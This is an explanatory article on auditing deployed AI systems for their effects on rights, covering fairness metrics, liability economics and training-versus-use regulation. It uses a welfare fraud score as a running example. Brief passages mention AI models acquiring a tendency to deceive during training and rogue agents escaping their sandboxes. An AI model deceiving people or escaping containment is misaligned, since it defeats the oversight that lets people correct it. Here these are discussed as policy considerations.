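# Auditing AI systems after deployment for their effects on rights

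## What does it mean to audit an AI system after deployment?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against a stated standard, by people who did not build it. Some audits take place before a system is deployed. An audit after deployment uses evidence of what has happened to people, such as who lost a benefit, who never got an interview, or whose loan application failed. The practice is more closely related to work from the civil rights movement than to financial auditing. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa links AI auditing to studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws.

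Some policymakers, researchers and companies want AI regulation to rely heavily on audits of this kind. They think the law should regulate what systems in use do to people's lives and rights, and not how AI models are trained. Following one system through its whole life helps show what that would involve.

### A fraud score, from training to daily use

A hypothetical city welfare office pays benefits to 50,000 people and wants to find those who commit fraud. Agencies in Denmark, Sweden and France have used algorithms for the same job. The office hires a software company and gives it ten years of investigation files. Each file lists a claimant's age, address, household, income and nationality, and records whether investigators found fraud. The company feeds the files to a learning program, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its output matches the investigators' findings as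 closely as it can. The result is a *model* that takes in a file and produces a number between 0 and 100.

The old files cover only the people whom investigators chose to investigate, so if investigators used to scrutinise foreigners more closely, the model may well reproduce that bias. Regulation could apply at this stage, through a licence for training, a duty to document the data or a ban on certain inputs. Campaigners want Denmark to bar data on citizenship and nationality from its welfare algorithms, Fortune (2024) reported.

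The company then tests the model on the tenth of the files it held back, checking how often a high score coincides with fraud that investigators found. A law could require an outsider to repeat the test, or ban the sale of the model if its error rate exceeds a set limit.

For release, the company builds a product around the model. It adds a link to the benefits database, a screen for caseworkers, and a rule that any score above 80 opens an investigation and freezes the claimant's payments until the case closes. The model and everything around it make up the *system*. The freeze, which will cause most of the harm in this example, is part of the system but not the model. Before the office switches the system on, a law could require a certificate, an entry in a public register, or a notice to every claimant.

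*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that tests before release cannot fully predict what happens once a particular office uses a system on particular people, because the data drift away from the training data, people change their behaviour in response to the outputs, and new uses turn up. In the welfare office, rents jump and thousands of addresses change within a few months. Management hires more investigators and lowers the threshold from 80 to 60 to keep them busy. The housing department asks whether it can have the scores too. Nobody has retrained the model, but its effects on people have changed. The law can still intervene at this stage, through compulsory logs, audits, appeals, compensation or an order to switch the system off.

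The software company is the *developer*, the organisation that trains a model or builds an AI system. The welfare office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system on or for people. One organisation can be both, and often more than two are involved. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar point out in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) that a single organisation used to design and deploy an advanced model for a single purpose, whereas now one company tends to build a general model and many others adapt it. If the software company had built its fraud score on a language model from a large AI laboratory, a claimant with frozen payments would face two developers and a deployer, each of which could blame the others.

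An *ex ante rule*, such as a licence, compulsory test or certificate, is a requirement that someone must meet before training a model or putting a system into use. An *ex post audit* is a structured examination of a system already in use, which compares how the system has affected people with a stated norm.

### What counts as an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) give a fairly demanding definition of an audit in *AI auditing*. The auditor must be operationally separate from the team that built the system, though both may work for the same company. The audit must assess a concrete target, preferably one connected to a real deployment, against stated expectations. It must also aim at accountability, so a paper about fairness in the abstract doesn't qualify. They also describe the usual steps of an audit: identifying a harm to look for, choosing a standard, measuring performance against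 it, and reporting the result.

An audit of a welfare office's AI system might begin when a legal aid clinic notices that many of its foreign-born clients have had their payments frozen for no good reason. An auditor takes up the complaint and chooses the standard that honest claimants should face the same risk of a freeze wherever they were born. The auditor then reviews a year of cases, finds that the system froze payments for 4 percent of honest native-born claimants and 11 percent of honest foreign-born ones, and writes a report.

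The choice of standard can decide an audit's outcome. For years, American judges have used COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had rated high-risk, was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that COMPAS met another definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. The welfare office could likewise cite calibration to defend its 4 and 11 percent. As Vadlamani and colleagues note, analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if nobody has fixed the criterion. An audit without a norm fixed in advance can therefore end in a dispute over definitions. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a count of at least 21 mathematical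 definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive.

People also use the word "audit" to mean many other things. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) warns that the terms "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" risk losing their meaning because people so often use them interchangeably. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that an audit mentioned in a law may be a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. These two kinds of audit offer very different protection to a claimant whose payment has been frozen.

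An evaluation is a test, such as running 5,000 old files through the model and counting the errors. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting standards, treats an evaluation as the assessment that auditors run during an audit. The developer's own engineers can run the same test without conducting an audit.

An impact assessment is usually a forecast in which the office writes down, before launch, who might get hurt, how badly, and what it will do about it. But the terms are not used consistently. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes a "risk assessment" before launch and, afterwards, an "impact evaluation" of the system's effects on its subjects, which is very nearly an ex post audit.

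Continuous monitoring is harder to separate from auditing. The office might keep a daily count of freezes and set an alarm for sudden jumps. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) classifies this as ex post auditing, and Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to become continuous, with a running statistical estimate of the risk that a system is violating some constraint. But the daily count covers only what somebody decided to count. If the office never recorded country of birth, the alarm won't detect the 11 percent, and it takes an auditor to ask why the office left that out.

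An audit can begin without any breach of law. It can supply a court with evidence, but an auditor's report cannot by itself compel anyone to act. A lawsuit starts from an alleged breach and, if it succeeds, ends in an order that the losing side must obey. In October 2024, for example, 15 organisations filed a complaint with French courts over the algorithm that CNAF, the French social benefits agency, uses to detect undue payments.

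### The rights at stake

A *consequential decision* is one that materially affects someone's job, housing, credit, health care, schooling, benefits or liberty. The fraud score informs such decisions every day and can affect several rights at once.

Equal treatment is the right most obviously at risk, since the purpose of a score is to sort people. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent three years investigating the fraud algorithm of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. According to the European AI Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*, they found that it discriminated against women, migrants, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners.

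An auditor who only compared freeze rates between groups would miss the intrusion on privacy, which affects everyone the office scores. To score 50,000 people, the office must collect data on all of them, including the great majority it will never accuse of anything. In its report on Denmark's benefit system, Amnesty International argues that fraud detection algorithms combined with mass surveillance have made people give up their privacy unwillingly and sometimes unknowingly.

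Due process is the right to learn the reasons for a decision and to contest it before somebody impartial. A letter that reads "payment suspended pending review" gives the claimant nothing to contest. Some legal systems give people a way to get more information. *Case 6 Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (2026), a comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, explains that in Austria a person can ask an authority for information and, if it refuses, go to the administrative courts. If the courts find the refusal wrong, the authority must hand over the information unless that would violate confidentiality interests.

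The score can also affect the right to social security. The EU AI Act's *Recital 58* describes people who live on public assistance as typically dependent on it and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classifies a very similar system as high-risk, even though it only flags applications for a human case handler, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. A two-month freeze can leave someone two months behind on the rent, even if it ends with an apology. The European AI Fund describes another welfare scandal in which families fell into debt and lost their homes because they could no longer pay for them.

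A score used by a benefits office can affect a person's liberty, because benefit fraud can be a crime and an investigation that starts with a high score can lead to prosecution. By the time of sentencing, an American defendant may have been given a second score, by COMPAS.

### The proposal in three parts

The full proposal to regulate effects has three parts. First, independent people regularly audit systems that make or shape consequential decisions, and judge each system by what it has done to the people subject to it. Second, every organisation that runs such a system keeps an *intervention plan*, a written and rehearsed procedure that sets out who may restrict, roll back or stop the system, on what signal, and what replaces it. In the welfare office, the duty manager might have authority to switch off the score whenever weekly freezes double, and caseworkers would go back to checking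 files at random until someone found the cause. Third, auditors borrow methods from computer security, a field with long practice in examining systems that are already running. A standard one is the *penetration test*, an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

No single author has proposed the whole package. Ball (2025) and a co-author, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treat the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as central to policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The venture capital firm a16z firmly favours regulating use, but it asks that the law hold violators to account whatever technology they used, which falls some way short of a programme of audits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) comes closer, proposing an "AI Safety Management System" that would replace one-time certification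 with continuous evaluation in the real world. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that plans to rein in frontier AI now include independent auditors too, although the systems are changing faster than the methods for examining them.

Legislators have mostly combined rules that prevent harm with rules that respond to it. Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must assess whether it conforms with the rules and give it a CE mark before it goes on the market, and monitoring and market surveillance duties apply afterwards. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits count as high-risk. After amendments in 2026, the requirements for them will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The two approaches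 also overlap in practice. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that liability for damages compensates people after the fact and that the threat of having to pay makes companies more careful beforehand. They expect that an effective regime will need some combination of the two.

### Who acts on the findings

An audit produces information, and the quality of that information depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that this does not guarantee accountability, because somebody else has to understand and use the findings. Whether the findings lead to change depends on who holds power over the system.

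Metaxa recounts an early case in which one party had the evidence and another had the authority to act on it. In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, software that travel agents used to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from the search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. They had no authority over the software, but the US Civil Aeronautics Board did, and it opened an investigation in 1983. The president of American Airlines more or less replied that of course the system favoured the airline, since that was why it had been built. The Board eventually banned the practice as "display bias".

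After receiving the auditor's report with its figures of 4 and 11 percent, the director of the welfare office could raise the threshold again or end the automatic freeze. If the director does neither, a regulator with the right powers could suspend the system, a court could order back payments, and the city council could cancel the contract. Newspaper coverage could make any of these more likely. But someone has to hold one of those powers and be willing to use it, and this has been the weak point in AI auditing so far. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the intended accountability, and that recalls, redesigns and restrictions on use are fairly uncommon results.

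## Why regulate the effects of AI rather than its training?

Audits have seldom led to recalls or redesigns so far, and people who want to base regulation on them mostly criticise the alternative, which is to regulate training. They say that rules on training target the wrong thing and require predictions that nobody can make. John deVadoss argued for regulating use in a February 2026 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Others who have made similar arguments include the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai, and a16z.

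Some supporters of regulating AI's effects rather than its training have money at stake. a16z, whose founders wrote *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), invests in AI companies and lists AI among its areas of focus on the website where the piece appeared. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he first made the argument and now has his own company, AMI Labs, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). But four academics from law, economics and management came to a related view in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024), so support for the case isn't limited to people who profit from it.

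### Where the harm comes from

A model only calculates numbers and does nothing in the world until somebody connects it to a system that can act. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) concludes from this that developing a model cannot be harmful, and that the law should regulate how models are used.

The fraud score illustrates this argument, because an inspector could have studied the model for a month before release without learning about the automatic freeze or the lower threshold that came later. Training may have added a bias against foreigners, but an auditor can find it by comparing freeze rates, without seeing the old investigation files.

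The argument for regulating effects rather than training is much weaker for models that act with little supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive would probably develop during training and stay in the model afterwards. Customers could hardly detect it, let alone fix it, and they might be the ones deceived. A developer might also create risks without involving customers, by using a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets or by guarding its algorithms so badly that a foreign government steals them.

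LeCun answers part of this by blaming the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment for running software that nobody fully trusts. If LeCun is right, the fault lay in the setting rather than the model, as Howard would predict. But the sandbox usually belongs to the developer, so a law that covers only employers, banks and welfare offices would not make sandboxes more secure.

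Howard would also require disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, and in some cases safety checks and audits beforehand.

### Measuring effects and guessing at capabilities

In spring 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun was happy for governments to regulate products but saw no point in regulating research. He asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. The first cars had bad brakes and no seatbelts, and people made them safer bit by bit. He thought AI would become safer in the same way, as companies tried products on a small scale and had to stop anything that did real harm. Ng also wanted gradual, closely watched releases.

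There is good evidence that attempts to predict what an AI system will be able to do go wrong. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it could still outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type get much of their ability from the computing they do while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Tests before release have the same problem. The commentary in Fortune objects that no regulator can foresee what a system will do with tools that don't exist yet.

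LeCun's car analogy has held up less well. In 2023 Ng said that an AI system escaping human control would remain implausible for decades, but by October 2026 LeCun was explaining to a reporter why agents had got out of their sandboxes. In the analogy's terms, the car now exists. Cars are also a slightly awkward precedent, because many people died while brakes improved. Society could absorb those early accidents one at a time, but it may not be able to absorb every harm from AI that way.

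Effects can also be hard to measure. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* gives the example of smartphones and teenagers' mental health. If phones did cause teenagers' mental health to decline, no single release was responsible. The harm built up as devices and apps spread, and an auditor who examined each app separately might have passed them all. The figures of 4 and 11 percent in the welfare example are clear because one office made the decisions and kept records of them. The argument from measurement is stronger for consequential decisions like these than for diffuse changes in how people live.

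People who accept that nobody can predict capabilities could also still want rules that apply before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are. Requiring disclosure of test results serves that purpose, and legislators don't need to know the results in advance to require it.

### Copies and small developers

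A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. Howard thinks this makes control of development futile. Companies and governments shut out of the best models would get them by bribery, blackmail or theft, or would train their own, at a cost he then estimated at about 100 million dollars. Volunteers could pool their gaming computers, as they have done for scientific projects. Howard argues that to prevent this, a government would have to watch what people do on their personal computers. In the meantime, a licensing system would leave the full models with a few large companies and give everyone else a restricted service.

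Ng contrasts AI with dangerous pathogens because a government can order a company to shut down its servers but can't recall a pathogen once it spreads. That assurance holds only for a model that runs solely on its developer's servers, not for one that thousands of people have downloaded. The last chance to prevent misuse of a downloadable model comes before release, so the ease of copying models is partly an argument for checking them early.

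Copying makes audits after deployment harder too, because nobody has a list of everyone who uses a downloaded model. An auditor knows where to find a welfare office, which can't easily hide that it pays benefits, but would struggle to find a fraudster who runs the same model on a laptop at home.

For now, there are few frontier AI developers to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten, which spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their systems. Howard imagines a regulator having to track a much larger group.

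How much training rules burden small developers depends largely on how legislators draft them. a16z argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated statute and a startup can't, and that startups already struggle to find computing power and skilled staff. This argument is plausible for a rule that covers every model. But Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a rule that would apply only to organisations spending more than 1 billion dollars a year on developing general AI models, a threshold that hardly any startup would approach.

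In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Howard extends the complaint to liability, warning that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could make them. On this view, responsibility should fall almost entirely on the person who applies the tool rather than on its maker.

### Too many uses to police

Rules on the use of AI apply to far more people than rules on models do, though they may look lighter. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments whenever a system made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care or education. It defined "decision" so broadly that it included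 the small choices leading up to the final one. A company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a language model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's hypothetical small business is a slightly inaccurate example because, by their own account, the bill exempted small businesses as users. A company with a few thousand employees would still have had the problem. It would also have had to answer technical questions about a model someone else had built, and some companies would probably have decided not to use AI.

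General models make this worse. Jeremie Harris told the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons that no one can count everything people will do with a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating it use by use would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. But in the same testimony, on openparliament.ca, he called for two kinds of rules at once, on models where the danger comes from the model itself and on applications in other cases.

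In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post from the day OpenAI demonstrated that model, Ball prefers regulating conduct to regulating uses of AI, which he calls the European approach. In the demonstration, GPT-4o guessed a researcher's mood from his face. The EU AI Act forbids using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, although a manager may lawfully look at an employee and draw the same conclusion. Under regulation of conduct, the law treats fraud and theft the same way whatever technology is involved, and legislators amend the general law where it falls short.

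The distinction is useful, but the example doesn't fully support it. A manager who glances round a meeting can't record the mood of 3,000 employees every minute of the working day. Scale can turn harmless conduct into surveillance, and a law written for human conduct may well have no rule against such surveillance because nobody could do it before.

### What existing law can do

a16z relies on the same idea of conduct. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and leaves hammer factories alone. Laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade contain no exemption for AI, so in a16z's view the state should enforce them properly, which may mean more money and some technical training for prosecutors.

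Regulating effects has been the normal approach to digital technology. Kretschmer and colleagues recount that since the 1990s, legislators around the world have made providers of digital services liable only once a breach of law has actually occurred. They regard strict advance control, as with nuclear technology and human cloning, as the exception. They also criticise the draft EU AI Act for requiring training data to be complete and free of errors, a standard that makes little statistical sense. They would rather rely mainly on liability, so that a company in breach would have to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it. This would also impose requirements on development, but through lawsuits.

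American developers already face some liability for the effects of their systems. An analysis in Lawfare explains that companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. A developer that is negligent in building, storing or releasing a system may have to pay for the resulting injuries and property damage.

The hammer is a poor comparison for a system that chooses its own steps. Leicht argues that the more autonomous an agent is, the harder it becomes to attribute its actions to anyone. An agent may work for many users at once, or on instructions so vague that it represents no one in particular. Existing law also regulates some products before they have any effects. LeCun himself cites drugs, aeroplanes and cars as products that governments rightly regulate, and governments check all three before the public can use them.

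Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, combines the two approaches more openly than most. In a talk reported by DataIQ, she told computer scientists that auditors can examine an AI system's code, logs and outcomes, much as they do when they audit people. She also said that some AI products perhaps need inspection, as buildings do, and suggested licensing computer scientists the way architects are licensed. By 2026 she had moved away from licensing. In InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, she places liability on the company as a whole and advises companies that build on other firms' AI to secure contracts that let them pass damages back to those firms.

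The American government has gone furthest towards adopting the case against regulating AI development. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models, or burdening the use of AI for any activity that would be lawful without it. States could still enforce general laws against developers and users. Hiring is lawful without AI, so a state law requiring audits of hiring software might well be invalid if Congress adopted the last recommendation. A government can therefore decline to regulate training without requiring audits of effects instead. Even this framework is partly forward-looking, since it recommends that national security agencies have the expertise to understand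 what frontier models can do.

Congress may not follow the recommendations. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want much heavier regulation, which would have to survive a presidential veto.

### When liability makes a company careful

If the law does not regulate training, the threat of having to pay for harm must give companies their reason to train and test carefully. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School worked out when that threat is enough in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984).

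In Shavell's model a company spends an amount *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* that it causes harm of size *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

The company minimises something else. It pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. Its own expected cost is therefore:

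*x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)*

If every victim sues and the company can pay in full, the two formulas are the same and the company takes as much care as society would want; otherwise, it takes too little.

Suppose the software company behind the fraud score now sells it to dozens of cities. For $2 million, it could test the score separately on foreign-born claimants and rebuild it where necessary, cutting the chance of a $50 million harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. Expected harm would fall from $5 million to $1 million, so a company that always had to pay for such harm would save $4 million by spending $2 million. It would run the tests even if no regulator ordered it to.

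Now suppose that only 40 percent of such harms come to light. Many claimants will assume that the freeze was an error in their own file, and few can afford a lawyer. The company's expected penalty is then 2 million without the tests and 0.4 million with them. The tests save it 1.6 million and cost 2 million, so it skips them, even though skipping them leaves society 2 million worse off. The company would break even on the tests at a detection rate of 50 percent. If audits raise the rate above that, the tests save the company more than they cost, and this is the best economic argument for auditing effects.

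Higher penalties could also lead the company to run the tests. At a detection rate of 40 percent, the tests would be worthwhile if the penalty exceeded 62.5 million. Some of that penalty may come from losses other than damages. *Economics of Tort Liability and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* notes that a lawsuit takes up staff time and harms a company's reputation even if the company is fully insured. If those losses came to more than 12.5 million on top of the 50 million in damages, the company would run the tests.

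None of this works on a company that can't pay the full penalty. Suppose every harm is detected, but the most the company can lose is 20 million. Testing then cuts its expected penalty only from 2 million to 0.4 million. That saving is again 1.6 million, so the company skips the tests. Better audits wouldn't change this, since every harm is already detected, nor would a larger fine that the company couldn't pay. It would need at least 25 million at risk, perhaps through a compulsory bond or insurance with a premium that depends on how carefully it tests. Otherwise a regulator has to require the tests directly.

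Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof. Even a very rich company would be if it caused a large enough disaster. The White House's framework could have a similar effect. If states can't penalise a developer for its customers' unlawful acts, the developer's expected penalty under state law for the resulting harms is close to zero, however rich it is.

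Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model, because the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do. It therefore sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. In one numerical example, possible harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than this standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 percent chance of a suit, or have $70,000 and face a 65 percent chance. The standard does better when they have $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance.

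Combining a standard with liability is often better than using either alone. In the first case, the best standard falls to 70 dollars once liability is in place, because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it anyway. It falls to 76 dollars in the second case and stays at 86.12 dollars in the third, where liability is too weak to add anything. For AI policy, this suggests a modest legal minimum before release, with liability and audits afterwards to push the riskier companies beyond it.

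Applying the model to AI requires some caution. Shavell at first assumes that companies know their own risks. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, and regulation does better when companies underestimate that danger. With frontier AI, companies and regulators may both be badly wrong. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts this in favour of liability, which can work while people still disagree about how likely a disaster is. But a company that is sure its model is harmless will expect to pay nothing, and if it is mistaken, it will take too little care.

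Shavell also points out that liability saves on administration because courts act only after someone is harmed. Regular audits lose part of that saving because auditors must also examine harmless systems.

Liability may deter useful products too. Leicht objects that a court doesn't weigh the benefits to people a system has helped against the harm to the person it has injured. Ball, in a later essay for Hyperdimensional, notes that innovative technologies have often had limited liability, and gives Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone masts as examples. Both points matter more for general models with many benefits that their developers can't charge for than for a fraud score, whose main beneficiary is the office that pays for it.

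### Regulating the company

Risks that liability handles badly seem to need some kind of rule in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply that rule to the company rather than to a particular model or use, which they call *entity-based regulation*. The law would apply to an organisation because of a fact about it, such as annual spending of 1 billion dollars, and would cover its training, testing, security and internal use of AI together.

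An AI developer that keeps updating its models and combining them with other software looks more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank, not just its products.

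Entity-based regulation also avoids some tiresome questions of definition. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define when an adjusted model counts as new. Under an entity-based law, the company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in its systems, and report sooner if it was about to make an especially risky decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to how strict the rules should be, but they describe options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo. One option in between is requiring companies to hire independent safety auditors before high-stakes decisions.

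A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. The harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Their fallback is to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, which is close to what Howard recommends.

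Leicht also favours rules on the companies that build AI, but acknowledges that if the law stops trying to control particular outcomes, there will be some scams and job losses, and some crimes will become easier to commit. Leicht thinks society should accept these harms because preventing all of them would mean preventing the technology from spreading at all, though someone who has lost their benefits because of a faulty score may disagree.

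Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes systems built for one narrow task, such as software that processes insurance claims. A welfare fraud score is also built for one narrow task, and the company that makes it would spend far less than $1 billion a year on general AI. Entity-based regulation would therefore do nothing for the claimants whose payments are frozen, and they would still depend on somebody checking how the score affects them.

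## How does an auditor measure what a system does to people?

An auditor measures how a score affects people mostly by counting and comparing. The auditor has to decide beforehand whom to count and what to compare, and those decisions can change the result. Suppose a company advertises several jobs on one website, and 1,000 men and 400 women apply. A program scores the applications, and 300 of the men and 80 of the women advance to an interview.

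### Choosing the norm, the people and the outcome

The auditor starts by choosing the norm the company should meet. American employment law offers two, each banning a kind of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of their sex, race or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that shuts out one group more than another when the job doesn't require that practice, whatever the employer intended. A program that isn't given applicants' sex can still have a disparate impact, for instance if it marks down gaps in employment and women have more of them.

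Charlotte Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the right test for software that scores résumés is whether it measures what the job requires, and that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already supplies this test.

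The auditor then defines the affected population. Suppose the website asked every applicant to record a video, and 100 of the 400 women gave up at that point while all the men continued. Of the 400 women, 80 advanced, or 20 percent, compared with 30 percent of the men. If the auditor leaves out the women who gave up, the women's rate rises to 80 of 300, or 27 percent, which is close to the men's. A company could leave them out by accident if it exported only completed applications. Neither count includes people who never saw the advertisement.

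The auditor also has to define the outcome. Interviews are easy to count, but applicants care more about being hired, and that decision mixes a manager's judgement with the program's. Ideally, the auditor would know whether the people the program rejected could have done the job well, but nobody finds out because they never got the job. Information about what was really the case is usually called *ground truth*. Where it is missing, lawyers and practitioners tend to compare selection rates instead, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026).

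### Gathering the evidence

The most direct evidence is the company's decision records, with one row for each applicant and columns for the score and the result. These records cover real applicants, often all of them, so they're the best source for measuring the size of a gap in results between groups. They are much weaker evidence of what caused the gap, and they leave out anything the company didn't write down. Getting them is often the hardest part of the audit.

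Auditors can test a system without its records by submitting *paired test applications*. They write two applications with the same qualifications, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and see which one advances. Because everything else is equal, a consistent difference must come from the name. However, the method only tests what the auditor thought to vary. If the system marks down career breaks and neither application has one, the test won't detect the problem. A name can suggest class or age as well as sex. Invented applicants may also differ from real ones, so the gap in a paired test may not be the same size as the gap among real applicants.

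To audit a platform that decides what people see, auditors can use *simulated users*, which are scripted accounts that imitate people browsing. An auditor might create 100 pairs of accounts with the same browsing history, mark one account in each pair as male and the other as female, and record which job advertisements the platform shows to each. The auditor should also include some pairs of identical accounts to measure noise, because even identical accounts often get different advertisements. Scripts can collect a lot of data cheaply, but they don't get bored, click by mistake or ask a friend, so the platform may show them different content than it would show a person.

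Real users can *donate data* instead, for example by installing a browser extension that copies what a platform shows them. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than simulated data. But volunteers may be younger, more technical or angrier at the platform than other users, and the auditor can correct for this only if they know how the two groups differ.

*Interviews* with affected people can reveal harms that nobody had thought to count. An interviewer might learn that women gave up on the video because they had to record it at home with children in the room. One audit of child welfare algorithms, described by Birhane and colleagues, relied on workshops with front-line staff and families. Interviews can't establish how common a harm is, since 20 people who agreed to talk are not a random sample. They are most useful early, when auditors are deciding what to measure, and at the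 end, when they have a number to explain.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The auditor can use the hiring company's records to calculate the *impact ratio*, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Men advanced at a rate of 30 percent and women at 20 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The company falls short, because it would have needed to advance 96 women to reach 0.8, and 120 to match the men's rate. If it had left the 100 women who gave up on the video out of the calculation, its ratio would have been 0.89 and it would have passed.

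The four-fifths rule is quick and easy to apply, but the result depends on whether the auditor counts the good outcome or the bad one. In the welfare office described earlier, the fraud score froze payments for 4 percent of honest native-born claimants and 11 percent of honest foreign-born ones. This means 96 percent and 89 percent kept their payments, a ratio of 0.93, so the office would pass if the auditor counted kept payments, even though honest foreign-born claimants were almost three times as likely to be cut off.

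The result also depends on which stages of the process the auditor measures. If women advance at 85 percent of the men's rate in each of two screenings, each screening passes on its own, but women get through both at 72 percent of the men's rate.

The rule's official status in the United States is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, as the law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

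The EEOC wants to go further and rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a case on disparate impact liability is also heading to the Supreme Court. Auditors can keep calculating the ratio whatever happens, and New York City's own law requires it.

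### Could the gap be chance?

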